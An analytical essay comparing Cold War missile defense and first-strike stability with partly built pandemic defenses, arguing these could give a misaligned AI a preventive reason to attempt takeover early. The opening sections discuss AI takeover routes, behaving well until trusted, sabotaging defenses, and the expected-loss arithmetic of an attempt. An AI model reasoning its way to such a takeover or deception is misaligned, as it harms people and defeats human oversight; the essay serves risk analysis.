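# Missile defense, first-strike instability and the case for worrying about half-built biodefenses

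## The comparison and what it claims

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy incoming warheads before they reach their targets. During the Cold War, many strategists came to believe that such a system could make nuclear war more likely, particularly a partial one that could stop a small or weakened attack but not a full one. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defenses by treaty in 1972. Defenses against pandemics could raise a similar worry. A country that stores respirators, cleans its indoor air and learns to spot outbreaks early becomes harder to harm with a pathogen, but this work takes years, and anyone counting on a pathogen as a weapon can watch its progress. A hostile AI system might therefore do better to act before the work is finished.

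Nobody seems to have made this comparison in print. Its two halves come from separate literatures, one on nuclear strategy and one on AI takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies Cold War deterrence to AI, but it considers states deterring other states. Luisa Rodriguez, presenting an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, lists better missile defense among the ways AI might undo nuclear deterrence, again between governments. The closest match is *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* (Wiblin and Greenblatt, 2025), an interview with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They discuss AIs that strike early because their chance of success is shrinking, but in their example it shrinks because of progress in AI safety research and human oversight.

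### Mutual deterrence and exposed cities

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Mutual deterrence exists when two rivals both have this capability and each refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. It requires that enough of each side's weapons survive a first strike and can reach something the attacker cannot bear to lose, but it does not require goodwill or equal arsenals.

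By 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden already disagreed about what the atomic bomb was for. Brodie thought of it as a weapon against cities, while Borden expected a future war to open with an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, since cities could be attacked later. By the early 1950s, the Strategic Air Command kept its bombers and bombs on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack of the kind Borden feared might have destroyed them. One remedy under discussion was to launch the bombers first if a Soviet attack looked imminent. The prospect of large, well-protected forces on both sides did not look reassuring at the time either. In 1955, a scientific committee advising President Eisenhower predicted that neither country would be able to win a nuclear war by the mid-1960s. The committee expected that period to be dangerous and recommended ways to delay it.

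In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the stability of the balance mattered more than equality between the two sides. Later strategists use the term first-strike stability for a condition in which neither side gains much by striking first, even in a crisis. Schelling considered a weapon "good" if it could only hit the opponent's society, because it could not disarm him, and "bad" if it reduced his ability to strike back, because it rewarded striking first. By this reasoning, exposed cities came to look like a safeguard. A government that left its cities unprotected was in effect pledging restraint, and it withdrew that pledge if it began to shield them.

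In 1967 Paul Doty, an American scientist active in arms control, called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live", though one that had worked. On 25 June that year, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, put the case against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused. His reaction deserves some weight because American experts tended to assume that Soviet planners reasoned as they did, and the Russian archives that might have shown whether this was true were still closed in 2013.

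### Misaligned AI, takeover and biodefenses

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Pursuing most such goals would do limited damage. The comparison concerns takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. An AI might attempt this without hating people, if it had a large enough project of some other kind and found or expected that people would get in its way.

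Writers on AI takeover treat a pandemic as one route among several. In Greenblatt's list, an AI might invent technologies that gave it military power, or persuade people to act against their own interests. It might seize robot armies that governments had built to compete with each other. Or it might behave well for years while people handed it the economy and the armed forces, which he thinks may be the most plausible route. Biological weapons matter mainly if an AI escapes its developer's control, builds its own industrial base, and then kills most of the population. He thinks AIs that work fast and coordinate very well might manage this without superhuman ability. But the AI would still need robots or human followers to keep its machines running afterwards, and he is unsure how soon it could have them.

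How much a biological attack matters to an AI depends on its other options. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a rogue superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would find another means of attack if people blocked the obvious ones, and that trying to harden the whole world would almost certainly fail. If that is right, biodefenses barely change such an AI's prospects and so give it little reason to hurry. The comparison with missile defense works only for an AI in a middle range, one that could use a pathogen but has few good alternatives.

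People disagree about whether defenses could hold against a superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considered biotechnology, hacking and persuasion as tools for killing everyone and found none of them certain to work, largely because people could develop defensive technology. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that in the scenario he was criticising, AIs would be developing that technology and could withhold any part that stood in their way. An AI that could quietly sabotage a defense from the inside would also have less need to strike before that defense was finished. The Cold War had no equivalent, because neither superpower relied on the other to build its interceptors.

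Biodefenses, or hardening, are measures that make a population harder to harm with a pathogen. *The four pillars*, a forum post that draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, sorts them into protective equipment such as respirators, buildings with physical barriers and sterilized air, early-warning systems that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, and medical countermeasures that scientists develop after identifying the threat. The post emphasizes the first three because any pathogen, however clever its design, has to enter a body to do harm and spread widely to cause a catastrophe. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, another forum post, argues for air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light because they work without anyone having to remember them. It adds that they might discourage human attackers, who would see little point in an attack that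 was likely to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. A commenter under the post, who also had human attackers in mind, asked what weapon a discouraged attacker would turn to instead.

This equipment arrives gradually, and much of it may never arrive. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists things society could buy, including stockpiled equipment, vaccine distribution plans, wastewater monitoring and indoor air treatment. It cites COVID-19, with 15 to 35 million excess deaths, as a case where great harm did not lead to an adequate response. Governments that do act will probably order equipment in batches and refit buildings a few at a time. Their populations would then be only partly protected for years, and the comparison is about that period.

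### The argument

In its barest form the argument runs:

1. A partial missile defense can give someone a reason to strike early.
2. Biodefenses that people build gradually resemble a partial missile defense in the respect that creates this reason.
3. So biodefenses that people build gradually can give a misaligned AI a reason to strike early.

A missile shield could lead to a first strike in three ways. Its owner might attack, trusting the shield to stop whatever missiles the victim had left. A rival might attack because it feared that the owner was about to. Or a rival with no particular fear of attack might strike before the shield was finished, because its own missiles would be less effective afterward. Each mechanism depends on different conditions. Most of the argument's difficulty lies in showing that respirators share the mechanism that made interceptors dangerous, because other similarities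 don't support the comparison without it.

The conclusion is also limited, because an AI with a reason to act early can have a better reason to wait. If it expects to control more factories and robots next year, that may outweigh the weapon's gradual loss of effectiveness. If it can get most of what it wants peacefully, it may have no use for the weapon.

### Preemption and prevention

Preemption is attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. A man in a bar who sees a stranger draw back his fist and hits him first has acted preemptively. Prevention is attacking now because one expects to be weaker later. A boy whose younger brother is growing fast may pick a fight over the bigger bedroom this summer because he expects he would lose that fight next summer, even though his brother has not threatened him and may have no plans to fight.

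The two cases call for different remedies. The man in the bar would have kept his hands down if he had known that the stranger was only stretching, and much Cold War diplomacy aimed to provide this kind of reassurance. In 1955, for example, Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, so that each could see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet government refused, arguing that the photographs could help someone plan one. Reassurance about present intentions does not help the older brother, because his trouble is that the other boy is growing.

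Stockpiling respirators does not threaten anyone with attack. If an AI acted against people because it saw the stockpile growing, its motive would be preventive. It might also have a preemptive motive, for instance if it believed that its developers were about to shut it down, but the respirators would not cause that belief. So the comparison with missile defense is most likely to hold for a rival that acts before the defense is complete. It is much harder to apply to the better-known Cold War fear, in which two governments in a crisis each fear the other will strike first.

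### A likelier attempt and a worse outcome

If the argument is sound, it shows that half-built biodefenses can make a takeover attempt more likely or bring it forward. Showing that this leaves humanity worse off would take a separate argument, because the same defenses also make an attempt less likely to succeed.

A little arithmetic separates the claims. Let *p* be the chance that an AI makes an attempt and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let *L* be the loss if it succeeds and *F* the loss if it fails, which is not zero, since a failed attempt may still kill a great many people. The expected loss is then

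*p* × [*s* × *L* + (1 − *s*) × *F*].

In an invented example, *L* is 100. Without biodefenses, the chance of an attempt is 20 percent and its chance of success is 50 percent. With half-built ones, the chance of an attempt rises to 30 percent, but its chance of success drops to 20 percent. If a failed attempt causes a loss of 10, the expected loss falls from 11 to 8.4, and people are better off even though an attempt is more likely. If a failed attempt causes a loss of 40, the expected loss rises from 14 to 15.6. The expected loss is the same with or without the half-built biodefenses when a failed attempt causes a loss of about 29. In this example, then, whether they help depends on how bad a failed attempt would be as well as on how much the AI's behaviour changes.

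The formula leaves out timing, which could favour people because an earlier attempt would probably come from a weaker AI. Greenblatt hopes to make misaligned AIs choose between acting aggressively early, when people might catch them, and doing useful work until the danger has passed. People who caught such an attempt could study it, fix what had allowed it and show others that the danger was real. But he says safety measures have to improve faster than the AIs do, or the window will widen instead of closing. He also worries that a warning without massive damage or deaths might not bring a strong response. An attempt with a pathogen could cause such deaths, and the number would depend partly on how complete the biodefenses were.

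## How a partial missile defense can reward striking first

### An example with 1,000 warheads

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads. Each keeps most of its warheads on a few airfields and on missiles that carry several warheads apiece, so whichever country strikes first can destroy 900 of the other's. One country, the owner, then builds a missile defense around its cities that can stop 100 warheads, while the other, the rival, has no defense.

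If the rival strikes first with all 1,000 warheads, 900 get through, and the owner's cities suffer about as much as they would without the defense. If the owner strikes first, the rival has only 100 warheads left, and the defense stops them all. The defense is therefore much more useful to the owner if it strikes first.

The defense stops 100 warheads either way, but that saves nearly everything when only 100 are fired and very little when 1,000 are. An attacker would aim its first warheads at the biggest cities and most important industries and its later ones at whatever remained, so damage rises steeply at first and then levels off. Glenn Kent was an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, which does much of its research for the US military. His RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), gives a rough estimate he and his colleagues made in the 1980s. They found that 2,000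 weapons would destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued, such as its people and industry, but only about 55 percent of the Soviet equivalent, which was more spread out.

The example leaves out the warheads an attacker would use against the other side's forces. If the rival used 300 that way, 700 would head for the owner's cities, and the 600 that got through would still ruin them. If the interceptors guarded the owner's missile bases instead of its cities, more of its weapons would survive an attack, and the rival would have less reason to attempt one.

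Kent used the term "conditional survival" for the position of a country whose defense can stop what remains of a rival's force after a first strike, but not the whole force. Such a country survives only if it strikes first. He contrasted this with "assured survival," in which a defense can stop everything the rival has.

Striking first offered an advantage even before anyone built a missile defense. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin opened a book on arms control by calling this advantage "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons", as Schelling recalled in his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013). The defense makes striking first more tempting because it would stop the 100 warheads that would otherwise hit the attacker in retaliation, a loss few governments would accept.

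### Temptation, fear and new weapons

A missile defense can also lead the rival to build more weapons. This effect is worth separating from the owner's temptation to strike first and the rival's fear of that temptation, because the new weapons can sometimes remove both.

In the example, a country with the missile defense gains nothing by starting a war if it has no reason to expect an attack. But in a crisis, its leaders may be tempted to strike first because they think war may come whatever they do. No warheads would reach their cities if they struck first, while 900 might if they waited. Even leaders who are neither aggressive nor reckless could find that difference hard to ignore.

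The rival can make the same calculation. If it waits and the owner strikes, none of its 100 surviving warheads get through. If it strikes first, 900 of its warheads arrive, although 100 hit it in return. So even a rival that doesn't want war may attack because it expects the owner to. This can happen even if the defense doesn't work, as long as the rival thinks that it might or that the owner believes it does.

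According to Schelling's foreword to Colby and Gerson, McNamara made a version of this argument to the Senate. He said he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. When some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy the United States could disarm, he answered that Soviet leaders would never consider attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable to an American attack.

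Building more weapons is slower and does not require anyone to fire one. Suppose the rival puts another 100 warheads on submarines that the owner cannot find. After a first strike, the rival would have 200 left and 100 would get through, as many as before the owner built its defense. The owner has wasted its money and the rival has spent some too, but the owner is no more tempted to strike first than it was before it built the defense. In the early 1960s, Kent studied ways to limit the damage that a Soviet attack could do to the United States. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such effort with a larger attack, at less expense.

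Much depends on where the rival puts its new warheads. If it doubles the number on its existing missiles and bombers, a first strike against it leaves 200 of its 2,000 warheads, and 100 again get through the defense. But the rival would now lose 1,800 warheads by waiting, and could launch all 2,000 at the defense's owner by going first. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) modelled two equal forces of 1,000 missiles. When each missile carried three warheads, the cost of striking first was only about 60 percent of the cost of striking second. With one warhead per missile, the advantage nearly disappeared, because an attacker could no longer destroy several warheads by hitting a single target.

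None of this arithmetic captures a rival's preventive motive for striking before the defense is complete.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If the owner of the defense knows that its rival may attack out of fear, it has a new reason to attack first, which gives the rival more to fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational players attacked even though neither wanted to. He returned to the question in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), where he compared the two sides to a householder and a burglar who may both have guns. Both might prefer that nobody shoot, but the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder expects him to, and this reasoning has no obvious end.

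One way to model this gives each link in the chain its own probability. If *P*₁ is the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, *P*₂ the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, and so on, the chance that he shoots is

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

Schelling rejected this because each number in the series would have to be guessed separately. Even if we knew the first six, we could not work out the seventh from the situation. He wanted a model in which the players' fears followed from a few known facts, and he built one as a game.

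Each player scores 1 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 0.5 and the victim −0.5. If both attack, both score 0. Both do best under peace, and two players who were sure of each other would choose it. Schelling then added a probability that each player attacks even when he should not, through irrationality, a mistake, or a hidden preference for war. Both players know these probabilities.

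Suppose that each chance is 20 percent. A player who decides to attack will catch a peaceful opponent unprepared 80 percent of the time, so his expected score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If both decide against attacking, each can expect 0.64, even allowing for accidents on both sides, so they choose peace. If each chance is 80 percent, attacking gives an expected score of 0.1 and holding back gives 0.04, so both attack. With these payoffs, the players switch from peace to attack at 50 percent. If only one player is that dangerous, the other attacks him in self-defense, and the dangerous player, expecting this, deliberately attacks too.

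Schelling did not find the spiral he had set out to explain. Either the initial danger is enough to make one of the players attack, or the players see that it is not and have nothing further to fear. Thinking about what the other player thinks does not add to the danger. He got the same result when he had the players take turns repeatedly.

To add missile defense to this game, suppose that it raises one player's score for a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.9, which is almost as good as peace, and changes nothing else. That player will now attack if he thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the other will. Both players could tolerate a 20 percent risk before, but he no longer can, so he attacks. The undefended player, expecting this, attacks as well, although neither has become more hostile or less rational.

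Schelling noticed that a player can therefore gain by making himself less able to surprise the other. He may even gain by improving the other's warning system at his own expense. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A defense of cities has the opposite effect, because it increases what its owner can gain from a surprise attack.

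The spiral does appear if people act out of fear. As the householder grows more frightened, he becomes more likely to shoot. The burglar sees this and grows more frightened himself, so a small danger gets larger. Schelling thought a group might behave similarly even if none of its members panicked. If a government decided by vote, and its members differed in how much danger they would tolerate, each rise in the estimated danger would lead a few more to vote for striking first. This may describe a cabinet in a crisis better than the game does.

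### The first-strike stability index

Kent also objected to the usual test of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by doing nothing, and assumed the second loss was zero. A fairly modest American arsenal could pass this test. But in a crisis, Soviet leaders might fear an American attack even if they did nothing. Their expected loss from waiting would then be what they would lose by going second, multiplied by the chance that the United States struck.

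Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used this comparison in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* to judge both countries' nuclear forces. They found no great reward for striking first at the time. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little by itself and might make matters worse, because the types of weapon and how each side kept them mattered more. Retiring submarines, for example, could remove weapons that an attacker could not reach.

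Kent and Thaler then reduced the comparison to a single number. They began with the cost of a war to each country:

cost = *D*(own) + λ × [1 − *D*(other)]

*D* is the share of what a country values that the war destroys, from 0 to 1. The first term is the damage the country suffers. The second is the damage it fails to inflict on the other side, weighted by λ (lambda). Kent set λ at 0.3 because he assumed that each country would care more about protecting itself than about hurting the other. If the war destroys 70 percent of what each country values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The cost is never negative, so even the winner does worse than it would have at peace.

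Each country has one cost if it goes first and another if it goes second. The index divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second for each country and multiplies the two ratios:

index = (US first ÷ US second) × (Soviet first ÷ Soviet second)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, while 0 means that at least one side could strike first and lose nothing.

In the example, suppose that 100 warheads destroy 40 percent of what a country values. Both 900 and 1,000 warheads destroy 90 percent, because few worthwhile targets remain by that point.

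| | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, no defense | 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43 | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Owner, with its defense | 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 1.08 | 0.03 |
| Rival, facing the defense | 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43 | 0.90 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 1.20 | 0.36 |

Without a defense the index is 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16, which is already poor. It falls to about 0.01 if one country builds a defense, and below 0.001 if both build the same one.

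If a country loses nothing in peace, it expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting whenever the chance of an enemy attack is higher than its ratio. Without the defense, that threshold is about 40 percent for each country. The defense lowers it to about 3 percent for the owner but only to 36 percent for the rival. However, the rival now faces an owner that might strike if it thinks an attack is just over 3 percent likely. The rival may well put the chance of that strike above 36 percent, and it would then do better by striking first too.

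How far the index falls depends on choices that could have been made differently. Changing λ makes little difference here. With λ set to 1, the index falls from 0.11 to 0.02. Replacing the ratio with a subtraction matters more. The owner's ratio shrinks to about a fourteenth of its old value, but the amount the owner saves by striking first rises only from 0.65 to 1.05. Canavan reports that American analysts used both methods and that the results generally pointed in the same direction. He also warns that any such formula is partly arbitrary. Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and did not claim that a particular value was safe.

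The index can also give a perfect score of 1 to a dangerous situation. If the owner could defend its whole country against all 1,000 warheads, it would suffer nothing and the rival would suffer the same ruin, whichever went first. The owner could then destroy the rival at any time. The index misses this because it measures only what a country gains by going first instead of second, not whether it would want a war or would rather have one this year than next.

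### How much defense is compatible with stability

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses that could protect the whole United States from ballistic missiles. Some supporters argued that such defenses would make the nuclear balance more stable. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, tested this claim with their index. They concluded that stability was robust at the time, and that nationwide defenses would generally weaken it if either superpower built them in competition with the other's missiles.

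Kent and Thaler made an exception for thin defenses. They thought there might be a level of American and Soviet defenses that could deal with an accidental launch, an unauthorized attack or an attack by a third country without undermining stability between the superpowers. The first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to exceed that level.

Suppose the owner's defense in this example could stop only ten warheads. It would still protect a city from an accidental launch. But if the owner struck first, 90 of the rival's 100 surviving warheads would get through, so the owner would have little more reason to strike than before. Whether a defense is thin or thick depends on the retaliation it would face. The same defense could stop the whole arsenal of a country with ten warheads. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* accounts for this by measuring the incentives of all the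 major nuclear powers, in every possible coalition.

Kent and Thaler also calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet defenses, using the forces of about 1989. Stability was fairly high when neither side had defenses and when both had very strong ones. Kent called the region in between a "sinkhole", where each side could avoid a great deal of damage by striking first. It covered American defenses able to stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet ones able to stop roughly 2,000 to 5,000. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986), Kent and DeValk had thought the two sides could move safely to strong defenses if neither could easily destroy the other's weapons or defenses.

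Kent remembered showing the chart to a senior official of the missile defense program. The official walked up to the screen, put his finger near the middle of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent took this as proof that analysis would not sway the program's supporters. The official may have cared more about limiting damage if war came than about reducing the incentive to start one. Kent accepted that these two aims conflict, since first-strike stability requires that neither side can protect itself much by going first.

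### Whether leaders calculate this way

A president probably would not divide 0.03 by 1.08 before ordering a nuclear attack. Davis developed this objection at RAND in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), and Kent was one of his reviewers. Davis began by writing short stories that ended plausibly in a nuclear first strike. He then looked in psychology for known errors of judgment that could lead to such endings.

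Most of the leaders Davis imagined attacked out of desperation or fatalism. They came to believe that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy would almost certainly strike if they did not. Davis thought that the vulnerability of weapons mattered but that analysts usually gave it too much weight. In his view, political leaders seldom defer to technical military calculations, and they tend to care enormously about saving even a small part of their country from destruction. Such leaders might refuse to risk their cities on a defense that had to stop all 100 warheads the first time it faced a real attack.

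Kent had allowed for much of this by distinguishing first-strike stability, which depends only on the two sides' forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, poor information and misread intentions. He did not think anyone could quantify crisis stability. He wanted to keep the design of the weapons from being a prominent reason to attack, whatever else went wrong in a crisis.

The beliefs that worried Davis also depend partly on the weapons. One was that striking second would be far worse than striking first. Davis hoped leaders would hear constantly that even a first strike could not save their country, because a leader who believes this has little to gain by hurrying. A defense that seemed able to stop a weakened retaliation would make this harder to believe, and a leader could notice that without seeing an index. Davis also pointed out that in a crisis the decision might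 pass to military commanders, who might think mainly about completing their missions and could have less information and poorer advice than a president.

The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that missile defenses would deny the Soviet Union a disarming first strike. It also argued that Soviet planners, like other military planners, would tend to overestimate their opponent's forces, which would make them cautious in a crisis. This is a reasonable argument about a rival who is calmly considering an attack. But a planner who overestimates the American defense will also overestimate its power to stop Soviet retaliation, and so may become more afraid that the United States will strike.

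The same habit would lead American planners to doubt their own defense. American leaders might then be little tempted to strike first, even while a rival strongly feared that they would. This seems the most plausible version of the danger, because it does not require any leader to stake the country's survival on an untested defense.

### Submarines and bombers

A more serious problem with the example is that neither superpower could have destroyed 90 percent of the other's weapons, because both kept some warheads on submarines at sea, where an attacker could not find them. Suppose each country in the example moves 500 of its warheads to submarines and leaves the other 500 on land. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of the warheads on land now leaves the victim with 550. The defense stops 100 of them, and 450 get through.

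If either 450 or 550 warheads would destroy about 80 percent of what a country values, the cost of going first is about 0.83 and the cost of going second is about 0.96. These costs are the same for both countries, so the index is about 0.75, roughly what it would be without the defense. A defense that stops 100 warheads hardly matters when enough submarines are at sea, which fits Kent and Thaler's finding that the balance of their time was robust.

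Submarines can only do this while they are at sea. In port they are among the best targets an attacker has, because one weapon can destroy many. Kent therefore recommended that both sides learn to be reassured when submarines are sent out early in a crisis, although many people saw any such alert as a step toward war. He thought it was even better to keep enough submarines at sea every day, so that nobody had to make that decision under pressure.

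Submarines raise the amount of defense needed to make a first strike tempting, but they don't remove the temptation. A defense that could stop 500 warheads would let only 50 of the 550 through. In one of Kent's illustrations, the United States has 3,000 warheads on undetectable submarines and another 800 on land that survive a Soviet first strike. A Soviet defense able to stop 3,800 warheads would stop all of them.

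Only the bomber force remains in that case, since a defense against ballistic missiles does not stop aircraft. Kent and Thaler concluded that effective bombers on both sides would be critical to any attempt to move to a world of strong defenses. The United States had a large bomber force, but the Soviet Union had a small one and kept few of its aircraft ready to fly, so it would have had few other weapons to use if American interceptors stopped its missiles. The sinkhole was therefore deepest where American defenses were substantial and Soviet ones were weak.

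## Why the superpowers limited missile defenses in 1972

In late 1966 the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted President Johnson to approve an American system called Nike-X. Its long-range Spartan missiles would attack warheads above the atmosphere, and its much faster Sprint missiles would attack them after they entered the atmosphere, where light decoys slow down and fall behind. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States should not use Nike-X to protect its cities from a Soviet attack.

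### McNamara's casualty figures

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compares two versions of the system. The lighter one would cover the whole country with Spartans and put Sprints around 25 cities, for about $10 billion. The heavier one would protect 50 cities for about $19 billion. For each system, the memorandum estimates how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviet Union ignored it or responded by building mobile missiles.

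| US deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 25 cities, Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 50 cities, Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

McNamara thought Soviet planners would look mainly at the last column, because it showed their second-strike capability. If they didn't respond, a U.S. defense of 25 cities would cut the deaths they could cause from 80 million to 15 million, and he was sure they would act to restore that capability.

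He made this case to Johnson in person on 6 December. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), he said that if the United States built the lighter system and struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. He called it "inconceivable" that Soviet leaders would accept that imbalance. He expected two decades of competition that would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off.

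The figures are rough, and McNamara warned that small changes in the pattern of attack could shift them a great deal. They also assume that the interceptors would work well, although Sprint had fully succeeded in one of six tests and Spartan was still being designed. Even so, McNamara's claim that a defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense" seems strange, because by these figures the heavier system would save 25 million Americans from a Soviet first strike, even after the Soviet Union had responded to the system.

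General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Johnson that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response to Nike-X. He thought the system might save 30 to 50 million lives and that countering it would divert Soviet money from other uses. He also believed it would show that the United States was not planning to strike first. McNamara expected Soviet planners to draw nearly the opposite conclusion.

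### The cost-exchange ratio

Much of the argument was about money. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker pays to get one more warhead through, divided by what the defender pays to stop it. If the ratio is below 1, the attacker can cancel an improvement in the defense for less than the defender spent on it.

Suppose that one more warhead costs $10 million and an interceptor costs $5 million. If a single interceptor reliably stops a single warhead, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 2, and the defender can keep up. But if the warhead arrives with nine decoys that look the same on radar, and the defender fires two interceptors at each of the ten objects, stopping the warhead takes 20 interceptors. These cost $100 million, so the ratio falls to 0.1.

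The defender also must place the interceptors before knowing where the attack will come. An Army study of Nike-X assumed that the Soviet Union would fire two warheads at every target. Kent, the Air Force general who later devised the stability index, pointed out that Soviet planners could skip the defended cities or overwhelm a few of them. He found an answer in a 1957 paper by Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Labs. Their method spreads the interceptors so that no defended target offers the attacker a better return per warhead than any other.

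A defender might have seven interceptors to protect three cities with 6 million, 3 million and 1 million people. Each interceptor stops one warhead, and one warhead that gets through destroys a city. Prim and Read would put five interceptors at the largest city, two at the next and none at the smallest. Destroying the cities would then take six, three and one warheads, so the attacker could never kill more than 1 million people per warhead. If the defender put all seven interceptors at the largest city, the attacker could kill 4 million people in the other two cities with two warheads.

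With the interceptors well placed, the attacker needs ten warheads instead of three to destroy all three cities. The defender's seven interceptors therefore force him to buy seven more warheads, and which side gains depends on whether the interceptors or the extra warheads cost more. Kent estimated that keeping 90 percent of Americans alive would cost about $1.70 for each dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles. Saving fewer people was cheaper but harder to defend politically, since McNamara told Kent that critics would say "Only 60 million dead" if 70 percent survived.

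McNamara's memorandum to Johnson shows how much the ratio depends on the attacker's aims. If Soviet leaders thought the threat of 22 million American deaths would deter Washington, they could restore it by spending $1 for every $4 the United States spent on defense. At 44 million deaths, the two sides would spend the same. At 66 million, the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar.

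At Austin, though, McNamara said the Soviet Union would want to be able to threaten about 80 million deaths again. By his own figures, this would probably have cost more than the American defense, but he expected Soviet leaders to do it because they needed a deterrent, whatever the price. He wrote that the United States must likewise keep its ability to retaliate "regardless of the cost and the difficulties involved".

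### Kosygin's objection

Kosygin, the Soviet premier, took this as an argument about the cost of killing people when he discussed missile defenses with British leaders in London in February 1967. An American diplomat copied parts of the British record into the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if every country could perfect its defenses, nuclear war would lose its force and mankind could live in peace. He thought a country that built defenses without adding offensive weapons was only protecting itself.

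He told the British he fully understood that one side's defenses would lead the other to develop new offensive weapons, and that interceptors were very expensive. But he expected governments that gave up defenses to spend the savings on more missiles.

Kosygin and McNamara met at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. McNamara urged both countries to limit offensive as well as defensive weapons. Kosygin criticised what he considered a commercial approach to the problem, and said later that day that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* places McNamara's talk at lunch on 23 June, the first day of the summit, while the National Security Archive dates it to 25 June.

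At lunch on 25 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson said he had delayed authorizing a full missile defense so that the two governments could talk first. He asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin refused to discuss defenses alone and saw little hope for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

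Kosygin may not have heard McNamara's full case. In August 1967, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and that he had found McNamara much more convincing in private (National Security Archive, 1967). The American added that the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished.

### A thin system aimed at China

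Johnson still had to deal with Congress, where McNamara thought about 40 percent of members would strongly favor a missile defense. On 2 August, Rostow told the president that McNamara had drafted a speech announcing a thin defense against China (Rostow 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*).

In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in San Francisco on 18 September, McNamara (1967) called second-strike capability "assured destruction". He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He warned that if the United States built a heavy missile defense, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. According to Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), he called this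 the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon".

He then announced that the United States would build a missile defense anyway. Wilson (1967) reported in *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved* that the system would cost $5 billion and guard mainly against a Chinese attack. The Pentagon soon named it Sentinel. China did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara had estimated that 75 such missiles would kill 10 million Americans without a defense and 1 million with one. If China had only 25, the defense might prevent every death.

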